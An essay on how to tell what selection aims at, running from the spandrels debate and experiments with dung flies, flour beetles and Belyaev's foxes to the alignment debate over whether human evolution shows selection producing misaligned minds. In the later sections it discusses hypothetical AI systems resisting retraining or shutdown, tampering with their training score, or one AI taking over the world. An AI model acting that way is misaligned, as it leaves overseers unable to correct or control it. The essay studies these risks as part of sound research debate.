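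Gould later said that he wrote virtually all of his paper with Lewontin, and that it attacked only the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. Neither of them denied that natural selection happens. Biologists have given several good replies. Queller (1995) thinks that John Maynard Smith, Ernst Mayr and Williams had already dealt with the paper's arguments, and attributes its lasting appeal to brilliant rhetoric.

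Mayr replied that asking what an organ is for has been one of the most productive questions in the history of biology. William Harvey asked what the valves in the veins are for, and this led him to the circulation of the blood. Mayr also thought biologists should try adaptive explanations first, because nobody can prove directly that a trait arose by chance. This is good advice on where to start, but a biologist who follows it still has to know when to give up on an adaptive explanation.

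Maynard Smith answered the charge more fully. He said that when biologists compare an animal with a mathematical model of the best possible behaviour, they assume that nature optimises rather than test whether it does. They test their guesses about what the animal gains and what limits it. A model can therefore fail, as long as its author states the guesses and measures them separately. Geoffrey Parker did this with yellow dung flies. The longer a male mates with one female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for the next female. Parker measured how fertilisation rises with time, and found that males spend about 156 minutes searching for a female and guarding her afterwards. From these figures he calculated that a male should mate for about 41 minutes, compared with the flies' actual average of about 36.

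Parker's prediction of 41 minutes qualifies as an independent specification because he could have reached it without timing a mating, and the flies' matings could easily have been much longer or shorter. Someone might propose a further explanation for the five-minute gap between the predicted and observed times, but that explanation would need its own test.

People who call a trait a by-product can also tell untested stories. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the spaces in St Mark's, which architects call pendentives, were only one of several ways to support a dome on arches, and that the builders may have chosen them because they make good surfaces for mosaics. Calling a trait a by-product is therefore also a claim about history. A biologist who makes this claim should say which other trait it is a by-product of and show that the two are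 connected.

Biologists can avoid much of this argument by doing the selecting themselves, because they can announce the target before they start.

### Wade's flour beetles

One such experiment began with a dispute about whether animals hold back from breeding for the good of their group. V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in the 1960s that they do. On his view, as Sinervo explains in *Levels of Selection* (1997), a group that limits its breeding avoids eating all its food and dying out, so restraint could spread because restrained groups last longer. Williams and others replied that cheats would take over such a group, because an animal that breeds freely leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours. Groups also die out far more slowly than animals reproduce, so selection between groups would usually be too weak to stop the cheats.

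Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, made selection between groups of *Tribolium castaneum*, a small beetle that lives in flour, as strong as he could. He set up 48 populations for each treatment, each with sixteen adults, and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he used the smallest populations to found the next 48 and discarded the rest. In another he did the same with the largest. In the control treatment every population founded one successor, so all groups left equally many successors, although individual beetles still competed within each group.

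The populations responded within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by about 200%. Selection among individuals also shrank the controls, from an average of over 200 adults to about 50, so an observer who had seen only the populations bred for smallness would have wrongly credited Wade with most of their decline. The evidence that his method worked is that these populations became even smaller than the controls, while those bred for large size stayed much larger.

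Cannibalism was only one of the reasons that numbers stayed low in Wade's beetle populations. In a popular retelling of the experiment, people who expected beetles to show restraint got beetles that ate their young. The insects certainly are cannibals, and Baer, Travis and Higgins (2000), in *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish*, attribute the evolution of population size in *Tribolium* to larvae that eat eggs. But on average, Wade's low populations did at least as well as the controls on every trait he had measured that should increase numbers, and yet they contained far fewer adults. When he looked at the populations one at a time, he found that some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade wrote that there are "many ways to achieve low population size", and averaging all the populations together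 had hidden them.

Wynne-Edwards's supporters had in mind groups that stay small because each animal has fewer young, so that there is enough food for everyone. Wade selected beetle populations only for a low number of adults on day 37. He got low numbers, but how each population reached them depended on the variation it already had. Having fewer adults was selected for in every low population, but cannibalism was selected for only in those where it kept the numbers down. The populations that laid fewer eggs look a little like the ones Wynne-Edwards described. Someone could make him look right by citing only these, or ridiculous by citing only the cannibalistic ones. The experiment also can't show what happens in nature, where no experimenter discards whole populations every 37 days.

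Choosing a target in advance doesn't guarantee that selection will reach it, as Baer and colleagues found in a similar experiment with the least killifish, a small fish from the southeastern United States. They set up eight lines of four tanks each and selected four lines for large populations and four for small. Every six weeks they counted the fish in each tank, kept the two tanks in each line with the largest or smallest populations, depending on the line, and used fish from both to restock all four. After six rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged about 160 fish per tank and those selected for small ones about 143, but the lines overlapped so much that the difference could easily have been chance. Baer and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection may work only when groups are very small or exchange few members.

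Selecting for a trait can move it in the opposite direction. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) describes experiments in which researchers tried to increase leaf area by breeding only from the individual plants with the largest leaf area, and got plants with smaller leaves. Other researchers selected individual beetles in the same way for a high rate of emigration and got beetles that emigrated less. Both traits depend on interactions between individuals. For example, a plant may have large leaves because it is good at stunting its neighbours, and a tray full of its offspring will then stunt one another.

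### The farm foxes

The best-known experiment with a target stated in advance began in Siberia in the late 1950s, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes. According to *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019), he started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms and bred from those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into the cage. Lyudmila Trut worked with him from the start and took over after his death.

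Trut reported the main figures from the fox experiment in *American Scientist* in 1999. The team usually let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed, and did not train the foxes, so any lasting change had to come from inheritance. They sorted the foxes into three classes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails at people. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the team added a fourth class, the "domesticated elite", which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The elite made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time Trut wrote the article.

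Belyaev was trying to breed tame foxes, and he laid out a scale of tameness in advance. The elite class extended that scale in the direction he had chosen, so it was not a new target, even though the team defined it after seeing foxes that belonged in it. The team had also defined it before the tenth and twentieth generations were born. Belyaev's successors had more and more tame foxes.

The foxes became famous for their other traits, however. Some had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, and the females' breeding season had changed. Domesticated animals often have features like these, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. The fox experiment seemed to show that selecting only for tameness produces the rest as well. In Sober's terms, tameness corresponded to the size of the ball and the white patches to its colour. Biologists looked for a common cause. In one theory, tameness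 involves changes to the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that also contribute to pigment, ears and jaws.

Lord and colleagues traced the foxes back to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred them for fur since the 1880s. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the industry, supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia, and genetic tests on 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment found only Canadian ancestry in the maternal line. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank with a silver fox lying calmly in his arms. The island's farmers had deliberately bred for white spots, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears. So the experiment can't have created these traits, although it might have made them more common.

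To test this, Lord and colleagues set three conditions for saying that selection for tameness caused a trait. The trait must have appeared, or at least become much more common, when the selection began. It must be significantly more common in selected animals than in unselected ones. And within the selected population, the tamer animals must be more likely to have it. No trait met all three conditions, either in the foxes or in seven other domesticated mammals. The frequencies they collected for the foxes include these:

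| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present on Prince Edward Island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Not known |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears were extremely rare in both groups. White spots and curled tails were more common in the selected foxes, but there are several possible reasons. The same genes might affect both tameness and coat colour. The difference could also be due to chance, since both populations descended from few animals, and gene frequencies can change greatly by luck in a small population. The researchers, who knew about the theory and could see the spots, may also have favoured spotted foxes without meaning to. If the same genes were responsible, we would expect the spotted foxes in the selected population to be tamer than the plain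 ones, but nobody has reported this. A genetic study of rats bred for tameness found that white spotting and tameness are not inherited together.

Belyaev chose his target before the experiment. Darwin had listed traits of domesticated animals in 1868, and Lord and colleagues say that Belyaev designed his experiment to find out whether selection for tameness would produce them. But the target was very broad. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the domestication syndrome and found that they named about forty traits in total, none of which appeared in all ten. The combined list includes both smaller and larger bodies, and both shorter and longer ears. A biologist could hardly fail to find at least one of these traits in a population of foxes, and the ones that turned up became famous. The selected foxes did not have smaller brains, although seven of the ten publications count a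 smaller brain as part of the syndrome.

The geneticist Dominic Wright and colleagues dispute this critique in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*. They grant that Lord and colleagues are right about some points concerning the foxes' origins, but argue that the critique's conditions are too strict and exclude features that almost all domesticated animals share. They would define the syndrome by the traits themselves, whatever caused them. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the evidence is weak even on that definition, partly because researchers have often compared domesticated animals with the wrong wild ones. One study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to be descended from domestic horses themselves. Lord and colleagues accept that all domesticated animals are tame, but say this is true only because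 we don't call an animal domesticated unless it is tame.

The foxes' history also affects the claim about tameness, although much less. The founders came from stock that people had bred in captivity for some seventy years, so the common claim that Belyaev turned wild foxes into tame ones in ten generations is wrong. In Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Elinor Karlsson, the senior author of the critique, says the traits were "preexisting in the population". Trut disputes her argument but admits that a small share of the farm foxes, less than 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive to begin with. Starting with captive-bred stock that included some calmer foxes seems to have helped Belyaev. When he tried to repeat the experiment with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up.

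Critics of Belyaev's fox experiment don't doubt that he bred tamer foxes, ScienceAlert reports. Tameness was a single trait that he named before he began, and a large majority of the foxes eventually showed it in a form that their fur-farm ancestors rarely, if ever, did. That is good evidence that strong selection for tameness can produce tame foxes from farm stock. The foxes are much weaker evidence that white coats and floppy ears come with tameness, because some of those traits existed before the experiment and people picked them from a long list after the foxes had them.

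## Reproductive fitness as evolution's target

Belyaev laid out his scale of tameness before he bred his foxes, but nobody set a standard for human beings in advance. People who judge how well natural selection shaped us usually choose fitness, since a gene's effect on fitness largely determines whether it spreads. Even people who agree on this standard reach opposite conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares look at what people want, and say that selection for fitness produced a species that doesn't care about fitness. Jacob Cannell judges by population size, and says that it produced one of the most successful species in history.

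### The case that evolution failed

In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines agents that, unlike real people, care only about fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and never with birth control. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became bad for them.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, they argue in their book of that name that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. One chapter compares AI training to human evolution. The argument, which both men have made for years, runs roughly as follows:

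1. Over a very long time, selection kept genes that raised their carriers' fitness and discarded the rest.
2. This produced human beings, who are intelligent enough to understand fitness and plan for it.
3. People don't plan for it. They want food, sex, friendship and children, and they use technology to get what they want even when it doesn't spread their genes.
4. So a process can select hard for one thing and produce a capable agent that pursues another.
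5. AI training also selects hard for something, so AI systems may come to pursue things that their developers never wanted.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022, posting as So8res) uses imaginary offers to argue that people don't want to maximise their fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same job better by calculation, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. They will also make up exactly for any loss of attractiveness to mates. A fitness maximiser would accept, but Soares wouldn't. In another, someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximiser would consider this about the best offer possible.

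In *A lot of people want kids*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence from behaviour to argue that many people want children, but hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete much harder for promotions and university places than for the chance to donate to a sperm bank, and sperm banks have to pay their donors. Most tyrants could have fathered thousands of children but didn't try. Birth rates are also falling.

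Soares says that people don't maximise fitness, which he hopes is uncontroversial. He also makes a stronger claim, that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way we care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argues that pursuing two different goals can lead to much the same actions in ordinary conditions, but to very different ones when an agent has the power to push each goal to its extreme. TurnTrout, a commenter on Soares's post, objects that this argument may prove too much. If a copy of you were exact except that it also valued coffee at $40 a month, it would be odd to conclude that the two of you would become badly misaligned as soon as one gained power.

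### The case that evolution succeeded

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell accuses Soares of criticising one detail of a design while ignoring its score. His own argument goes like this:

1. Selection's measure of success is something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species.
2. For about 10,000 years, human brains have reshaped the world to suit human wants.
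3. There are now more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as we would expect for a typical species of great ape.
4. If human wants conflicted badly with fitness, all that reshaping would have driven the number down, perhaps to zero.
5. So any conflict has been small in its effects, and the evolution of human intelligence was a success.

Cannell thinks a brain built to calculate fitness would probably have been a worse design, since our brains run on about 20 watts and have to rely instead on simpler desires that usually promote fitness. He doesn't see the many individuals who have no children as a problem for his view, because this is normal in most species.

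Cannell also puts the argument in symbols. Let *W*₀ be the world before human brains reshaped it, *W*ₜ the world afterwards, and *E* the fitness score of a world. Brains pursuing their own goals have turned *W*₀ into *W*ₜ, and *E*(*W*ₜ) is very large, which he says limits how misaligned those goals can be. The limit depends on what we compare *E*(*W*ₜ) with. That score is large compared with zero or with the score of a typical ape. But if *W*\* is the world that equally clever brains would have made by pursuing fitness itself, the mismatch has lowered fitness by *E*(*W*\*) − *E*(*W*ₜ), and we can't infer the size of that loss from a large *E*(*W*ₜ) alone.

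Cannell thinks it is unreasonable to judge evolution's success against the maximum possible. In one exchange, a critic guessed that the future would contain about 1% of the most that evolution could "value", and considered this a failure. Cannell replied that nobody calls a man with $100 billion a failure at getting rich, even if the most anyone could own is $100 trillion. By success he meant only avoiding extinction or something close to it. He suggested that he and the critic might disagree only about the word "success".

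This makes Cannell's target very large. If a species whose goals had nothing to do with fitness would still have had an 80% chance of avoiding extinction so far, then our survival supports the view that our goals are aligned with fitness by a Bayes factor of at most 1.25 (1/0.8). The factor would be much larger if such a species had almost no chance of surviving, but Cannell would have to show that.

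Cannell tries to do so with the archaeological record. He admits that we couldn't have observed our own extinction, so he looks at other species. If intelligent species often became too clever to reproduce, he says, we should find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early elephants, and we don't. Suppose *N* other species had reached that stage and pessimists gave each a 50% chance of dying out. The probability of finding no such extinctions would then be 0.5^*N* for the pessimists and close to 1 for Cannell, so with ten species the record would favour him by a factor of about 1,000. But we also know of no other species that built cities and survived, so *N* appears to be zero. Since 0.5⁰ is 1, the absence of ruins favours neither side.

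### Copies or shares

A blogger called TekhneMakre, commenting on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, rejected its first premise. On this view, selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, not their number of copies, and a gene can increase its share while the whole population shrinks.

TekhneMakre gives the example of a gene A that helps its carriers and harms everyone. To add numbers, let *p* be the share of animals that carry A. Each animal without it leaves 1.05 − 0.2*p* offspring, and each carrier leaves 1.1 times as many and passes A to all of them. While A is rare, the population grows by about 5% a generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by 10% a generation whatever *p* is, so A goes from 1% of the population to 99% in just under 100 generations. Once every animal carries A, each leaves 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 offspring, and the population shrinks by 6.5%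 a generation until it dies out. A succeeds completely if we measure its share of the population, but fails if we count its copies. A gene B with the opposite effects would make the species more numerous, but selection would eliminate it.

One of Cannell's defenders found it absurd to measure a gene's success by its share, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. But this shows only that selection can favour what we would call a failure. Cannell has a better reply: populations ruined by genes like A die out and others replace them, so selection between groups works against such genes. This is true, but such selection is usually weak, as Wynne-Edwards's critics pointed out. TekhneMakre says that nearly all the selection that shaped human beings happened within the gene pool, and the biology supports this.

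TekhneMakre also accused Cannell of choosing the target after seeing the result. If we pick an extreme result of a search and then say the search was for that result all along, no search can ever go wrong. TekhneMakre called Cannell's measure a "retcon", a change made to an established story after the fact. Cannell answered that some species left more descendants than others long before humans existed, so his measure wasn't invented for our benefit. That is an independent reason for counting copies. But in a footnote, he warns readers to be careful about any definition of peak fitness under which the currently dominant species isn't the winner. This undermines his reason, because anyone who follows the advice will choose the measure by looking at the result.

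### Which humans, and which evolution

Cannell and TekhneMakre tried to locate their disagreement in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre suggested that they were using two words differently. "Evolution" can mean the general tendency of whatever copies itself to become common, or the selection that took place along the line of ancestors leading to one species. "Humans" can mean individual people or humanity as a whole. Humanity does well by the general tendency because there are so many of us, but individual people do badly by the standard of the selection among human ancestors, which at every step favoured organisms that were good at spreading their own genes.

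TekhneMakre preferred the ancestral line as the unit because that is where the design work happened. Cannell preferred humanity as a whole, and compared it with the whole population of future AI systems. Selection makes many attempts and most of them fail, so in his view a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is not. He allowed that this comparison fails if the first sufficiently powerful AI takes over the world by itself, which would be like a single medieval person gaining magical powers. Cannell gave a 50 to 90% chance that the world such a person made would still score reasonably well on fitness, and he called this a scenario with a high probability of doom. So the right unit depends partly on whether there will be many powerful AI systems or one, and we can't learn that from human evolution.

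TekhneMakre also argued that the growth in our numbers is a poor guide to our goals, because people develop technology for other reasons and the power it gives them happens, for now, to produce more people. Almost any set of goals would have led us to farm and cure diseases, so to find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they no longer need power as a means to something else. Cannell objected that calling the growth temporary assumes the pessimists' conclusion, and that we should learn from history rather than predictions. TekhneMakre replied that people's intentions are part of history too. Many people who could easily raise more children avoid having them, and some, including TekhneMakre, hope to end the era in which DNA copies itself.

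By the end, TekhneMakre had given up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. Misalignment in the full sense requires an agent with goals for the long-run future, and evolution has no such goals. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects for X and produces a capable agent that pursues Y. Cannell still held that evolution has a measurable direction and that humans do well by that measure. But TekhneMakre's new claim doesn't depend on evolution having goals, and the size of the human population doesn't refute it.

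### Whether fitness is a target at all

Kaj Sotala disputes the premise both sides share, that selection favours fitness itself. He argues that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

He imagines breeding moths for a light colour that depends on one gene with a light and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two light versions, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark ones. The moths that look light enough to breed are all 36 with two light versions, 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of those with two dark versions. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, that generation will have 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The original population had 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the fitness of the light version is 5,400/120 = 45 and that of the dark version is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

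The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two numbers measure how strongly. It would be strange to say he was selecting for fitness, because whatever a process keeps has the higher fitness by definition. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness. The arithmetic is the same when birds select. In England's soot-blackened cities, birds found light moths more easily, and dark ones became common. When the air cleared, the light ones returned.

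Selection can favour a trait and then its opposite. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals, along with an antidote that protects them. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless, so selection removes it too, and the toxin becomes useful again. Sotala contrasts this with training an AI to classify pictures, where engineers reward the same thing throughout. He concludes that evolution gave us many wants, which we mostly still have, and never shaped the human mind toward a single goal.

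He argues that people have always limited their families, so contraception didn't break a link that had held until then. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births during one period of fieldwork, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers, who can put children to work. So our ancestors also weighed children against other things, and modern people may be doing the same in new circumstances.

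A commenter replied that the favoured colour in nature isn't arbitrary. A breeder can make any colour the fit one by choosing it, whereas dark moths became common in a sooty city because they survived. We therefore have a reason to treat survival and reproduction as the target, since they explain both the change to dark moths and the change back.

The commenter added that AI training can have a shifting objective too. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once, often by playing against each other. A program learning the board game Go, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did, might learn a tactic early on because it beats weak opponents. Once the opponents learn to defend against it, training stops rewarding it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas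 the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded first for winning and then for losing. But the bacteria always gain by leaving more descendants, so something stays constant for them too. Another commenter pointed out that if a species moves between cold and warm places, we can say that selection favoured long fur and then short fur, or that it favoured "long fur if cold, otherwise short" all along.

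The same history fits more than one description of the target, as with the frog that snaps at lead pellets. Sotala's argument shows that "selection favoured fitness" leaves open what an animal will end up wanting, but not that fitness is the wrong description. Sotala later accepted that a behaviour can stop serving its original purpose when conditions change, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training goal beyond recognition.

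*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar objection to the 2025 book. Selection favoured ancestors who did well in the environments they lived in, not ones who would maximise fitness in every possible environment. The post suggests considering dogs instead, since people deliberately bred them to get along with humans, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. But it also concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who played with them more.

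### Other ways to pick a winner

Cannell's count is only one of many possible scores for a species, and the choice of score decides which one wins:

| What we count | Which organisms come out on top |
|---|---|
| Individuals | *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny bacterium, with about 10²⁸ |
| Total mass of all living things | Plants, probably trees |
| Total mass of mammals | Cattle, with humans second |
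| Energy flowing through the organisms | Algae and grasses |
| Energy under the organisms' control, including fuel and electricity | Humans |

None of these scores is obviously wrong. Counting individuals favours small, simple organisms. Mass favours trees, which compete with each other for height. Controlled energy favours humans, because we run power stations, and somebody suggested this measure in reply to the complaint that none seemed to put humans first. With five scores available, someone could choose one that favours almost any successful organism. Cannell avoids the comparison with bacteria by comparing humans only with other great apes, but this requires choosing a comparison group as well as a score.

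Defenders of the failure verdict can reply that they chose humans because we are the only animals that understand what fitness is, and that they never claimed humans had won anything. A beetle that doesn't pursue fitness proves little, since it couldn't have done so anyway, but a person who understands fitness and still doesn't want it shows that understanding the outer objective isn't enough to make an agent adopt it. This is a good reason for singling out humans, and it doesn't depend on what humans turned out to want.

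### What counts as passing on a gene

Even if we judge individuals by how well they spread their genes, we still have to decide what a gene is. The *If Anyone Builds It* page describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery. The treatment would prevent every illness, lengthen life and leave the personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually be delighted for their children to have it, and conclude that people care about children and not about genes.

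A recent post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, replies that "gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, whatever that unit is made of, and that selection favours the second. If selection favoured the molecules, animals would pack extra copies of their genome into every cell, which they could easily do. They don't, and our red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. So if the treated children could still pass on their parents' traits, the parents would have lost nothing that selection favours. The post admits exceptions, such as pieces of DNA that spread by copying themselves within a genome.

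TurnTrout had already raised the problem with Soares. Throughout our ancestors' history, DNA carried the inherited information, so that history fits "spread your DNA" and "spread the information in your DNA" equally well. The same choice by the parents in the story fails on one reading and may succeed on the other. Soares agrees that it makes no sense to ask which of the two evolution wanted. He doesn't find this comforting, because an AI might decide that our own muddled wishes don't specify anything clear either.

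Sperm banks are better evidence than the imaginary treatment that evolution failed to align people with reproductive fitness. A donor passes on both his DNA and his traits, so a man who could easily donate and doesn't is neglecting his fitness, whether fitness means spreading DNA or traits. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says most people are still "somewhat" aligned, since they want a future full of people like themselves. It also suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left us less time for the work that eventually fed billions. A critical commenter on the post replies that nobody could measure this, but we can measure births, and people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could.

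### Whether human indifference is bad news

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that the failure verdict should make us more worried about AI, even if the verdict is right and people don't care much about their genes.

Garfinkel considers the opposite case, in which selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. We might then expect AI training to produce systems that cared only about preserving their weights, and such systems would have an obvious reason to resist being retrained or switched off. Since that outcome would be more alarming than the one we actually see, the one we see can't be a reason for extra concern. He adds that some of what selection did to us is reassuring. People whose genes made them likely to set themselves on fire left fewer descendants, and people today strongly want to avoid being on fire. Developers who train an AI to avoid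 violence are hoping for a similar result.

Garfinkel said the argument felt a little sophistical to him and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it. Its weak point is the comparison between genes and weights. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare fitness with whatever the developers are selecting for. By that comparison, a species that wanted fitness would have been encouraging, because it would have shown that a mind can come to want what it was selected for. Even then, developers might not like the result, because an AI that wanted only a high training score could try to tamper with the scoring.

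A commenter told Garfinkel that the worry about AI doesn't depend on evolution. Training rewards certain behaviour in certain situations, and many different goals would produce that behaviour, so we can't tell from the training alone which goal we will get. Garfinkel accepted this as a reason for concern but said that human indifference to genes adds little to it, and the commenter largely agreed. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, saying that the comparison is out of date because researchers can now study trained AI systems directly instead of relying on the analogy.

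### Whether fitness is an independent specification

Fitness meets the first condition for an independent specification, because biologists derive it from the theory of natural selection and would have derived the same measure whatever people turned out to want. Cannell can derive his count of copies from the same theory, but he says that the exact definition of fitness doesn't matter as long as humans come out well, which assumes the result in advance. His standard of success is also so loose that a human population of a few million would have met it.

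The failure verdict has more trouble with the second condition, which requires reasons to expect that the process would produce the goal in question. We have theoretical reasons to expect selection to spread genes that raise fitness, but not to produce animals that *want* fitness. A dragonfly's brain is too small for the idea, and a bigger one would use more energy than its benefits would justify. Our own ancestors survived and reproduced without the idea until very recently, and it is hard to see how a genome could specify it. So we can't say that evolution tried to produce animals that want fitness and failed, or use that failure to estimate how often training will fail when developers try to instil a particular goal. The human case does support the more modest claim that long and intense selection for X can produce a capable agent that wants something else. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*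 accepts this claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares must also choose whom to judge and when. Judging individuals makes sense because humanity as a whole doesn't want things the way a person does. The date is harder to justify. By one commenter's figure, women worldwide have about 2.3 children each, slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, so a verdict based on birth rates depends on the decline continuing. But groups who want large families may replace those who don't, and in a thousand years people may want children much more than they do now. Two centuries ago, when families were larger, birth rates would have suggested a much better match between people's wants and reproductive fitness, even though their basic wants were probably much the same. Evidence about the wants themselves, such as Soares's imaginary offers, depends less on the date, but it relies on people knowing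 what they would accept.

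## Human values as the target

Quintin Pope agrees that humans don't pursue reproductive fitness, but he thinks this may be good news. He explained why in an online thread about how people had changed their minds over the past year. He had become much more optimistic about alignment within two weeks, after thinking about where human values come from.

### The only process known to have produced human values

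Pope adds a second mismatch to the one with fitness. Natural selection also gave us reward circuitry, the innate parts of the brain that strengthen whatever behaviour leads to things like sweetness or warmth, and we don't maximise that either. If we did, we would want to "wirehead", which means stimulating the circuitry directly and giving up everything else, and most people wouldn't. Pope argues from this as follows:

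1. Human values come from an inner alignment failure.
2. Human beings are the only systems that have human values.
3. So inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe that has ever generated human values.

Pope suggests that researchers ask how to cause an inner alignment failure that is likely to lead to values compatible with ours, instead of asking, as they usually do, how to prevent such failures. He admits that his phrasing is partly sarcastic, and he still thinks inner alignment is a real concern, but he would rather study and influence the results of these failures than try to avoid them altogether.

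Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and raised the coffee objection against Soares, developed these ideas with Pope. They wanted to know how a mind comes to care about things in the world and not only about the signals that reach it. People care about dogs, for example, and not just about the sight of them. A genome can't list particular dogs, so some process between the genome and the adult must reliably turn crude rewards into concern for real things. Researchers who look for this process know in advance that it exists. Pope compares them to the Wright brothers, who learned from birds without having to repeat their evolution.

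### The second bullet

One respondent to Pope's post rejects his starting point, arguing that inner alignment failure just happened to produce human values, which nobody had set as a target beforehand. A gun that has fired one bullet can probably fire another, the respondent writes, but "I won't expect the second bullet to hit the first."

Pope's conclusion follows from his premises, but the second premise would have been true however we had turned out, because "human values" means whatever humans ended up valuing. If our ancestors had come to enjoy tormenting strangers, that would be a human value, and inner alignment failure would be the only process known to have generated it. So the fact that this process produced human values doesn't show whether it was aimed at them.

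The word "only" doesn't help much. Erosion is the only process known to have carved the Grand Canyon, but someone who pours water over another desert should expect a different canyon. Pope could answer that anyone who wants a second Grand Canyon should study erosion. That is good advice, and it doesn't assume that erosion was aiming at anything, but it leaves open how hard it would be to steer the water.

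Human values are also a suitable target for AI training, now that they exist. Whether training can aim at them is a separate question, and evolution is poor evidence about the answer.

### Judges who came out of the process

The people who judge how well evolution did at producing human values also hold those values. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* asks why evolution left us so pleasantly misaligned that we adopt children, buy malaria nets for strangers and would pay to keep tigers from going extinct. One trivial explanation it gives is that human behaviour looks nice to humans. The post also suggests that survivorship bias may play a part, since a line of intelligent creatures whose desires drifted too far from reproduction would have died out. It adds that the verdict could still change, because building an AI that kills everyone would show that humans had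 been misaligned.

One possible explanation for such approval, from the second-bullet reply to Pope, is that people tend to think whatever works is good because thinking so helps them. If social life had favoured uniformity, people would have learned to prefer it, and presumably they would then have approved of evolution for giving them that preference.

Joe Collman, who argued on the same side in the thread, said that if developers could put some other kind of agent, x, through a process like the one that shaped us, we should expect xs that care about xs, not xs that care about humans. If the xs are AI systems, he thought, people might end up as their pets "if we're very lucky".

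People who are kind to each other may care about humans in particular or about their own kind. For us, these are the same group, so we can't learn from kindness between people which kind of caring evolution tends to produce. Suppose a hundred planets, including Earth, each had an intelligent species that cared about its own kind. Each species could say that evolution had got the important thing right, but only ours would care about humans.

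The way we treat other animals is better evidence. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that very few people are vegan, and fears that an AI with our kind of niceness would treat us as we treat ants. Another commenter replies that if one person in *n* is as nice as we would want an AI to be, finding that person takes log₂ *n* bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of candidates. That is about 10 bits for one person in a thousand, and only about 30 for one in a billion, the most pessimistic guess anyone offered. The commenter finds it encouraging that such a crude search could make so much difference.

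Kindness to weaker creatures is a fairer target than "human values", because people often miss it. Some people are very kind, so human brains can reach it. But the calculation measures how hard it is to choose a kind person from those who already exist, and building kindness into something that isn't a person could be much harder.

### A pill about baobab trees

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates a similar problem with a thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

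Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection strongly shaped our values and that it doesn't track moral truth, and conclude that our values are unjustified. Sharon Street, one of the best-known debunkers, argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

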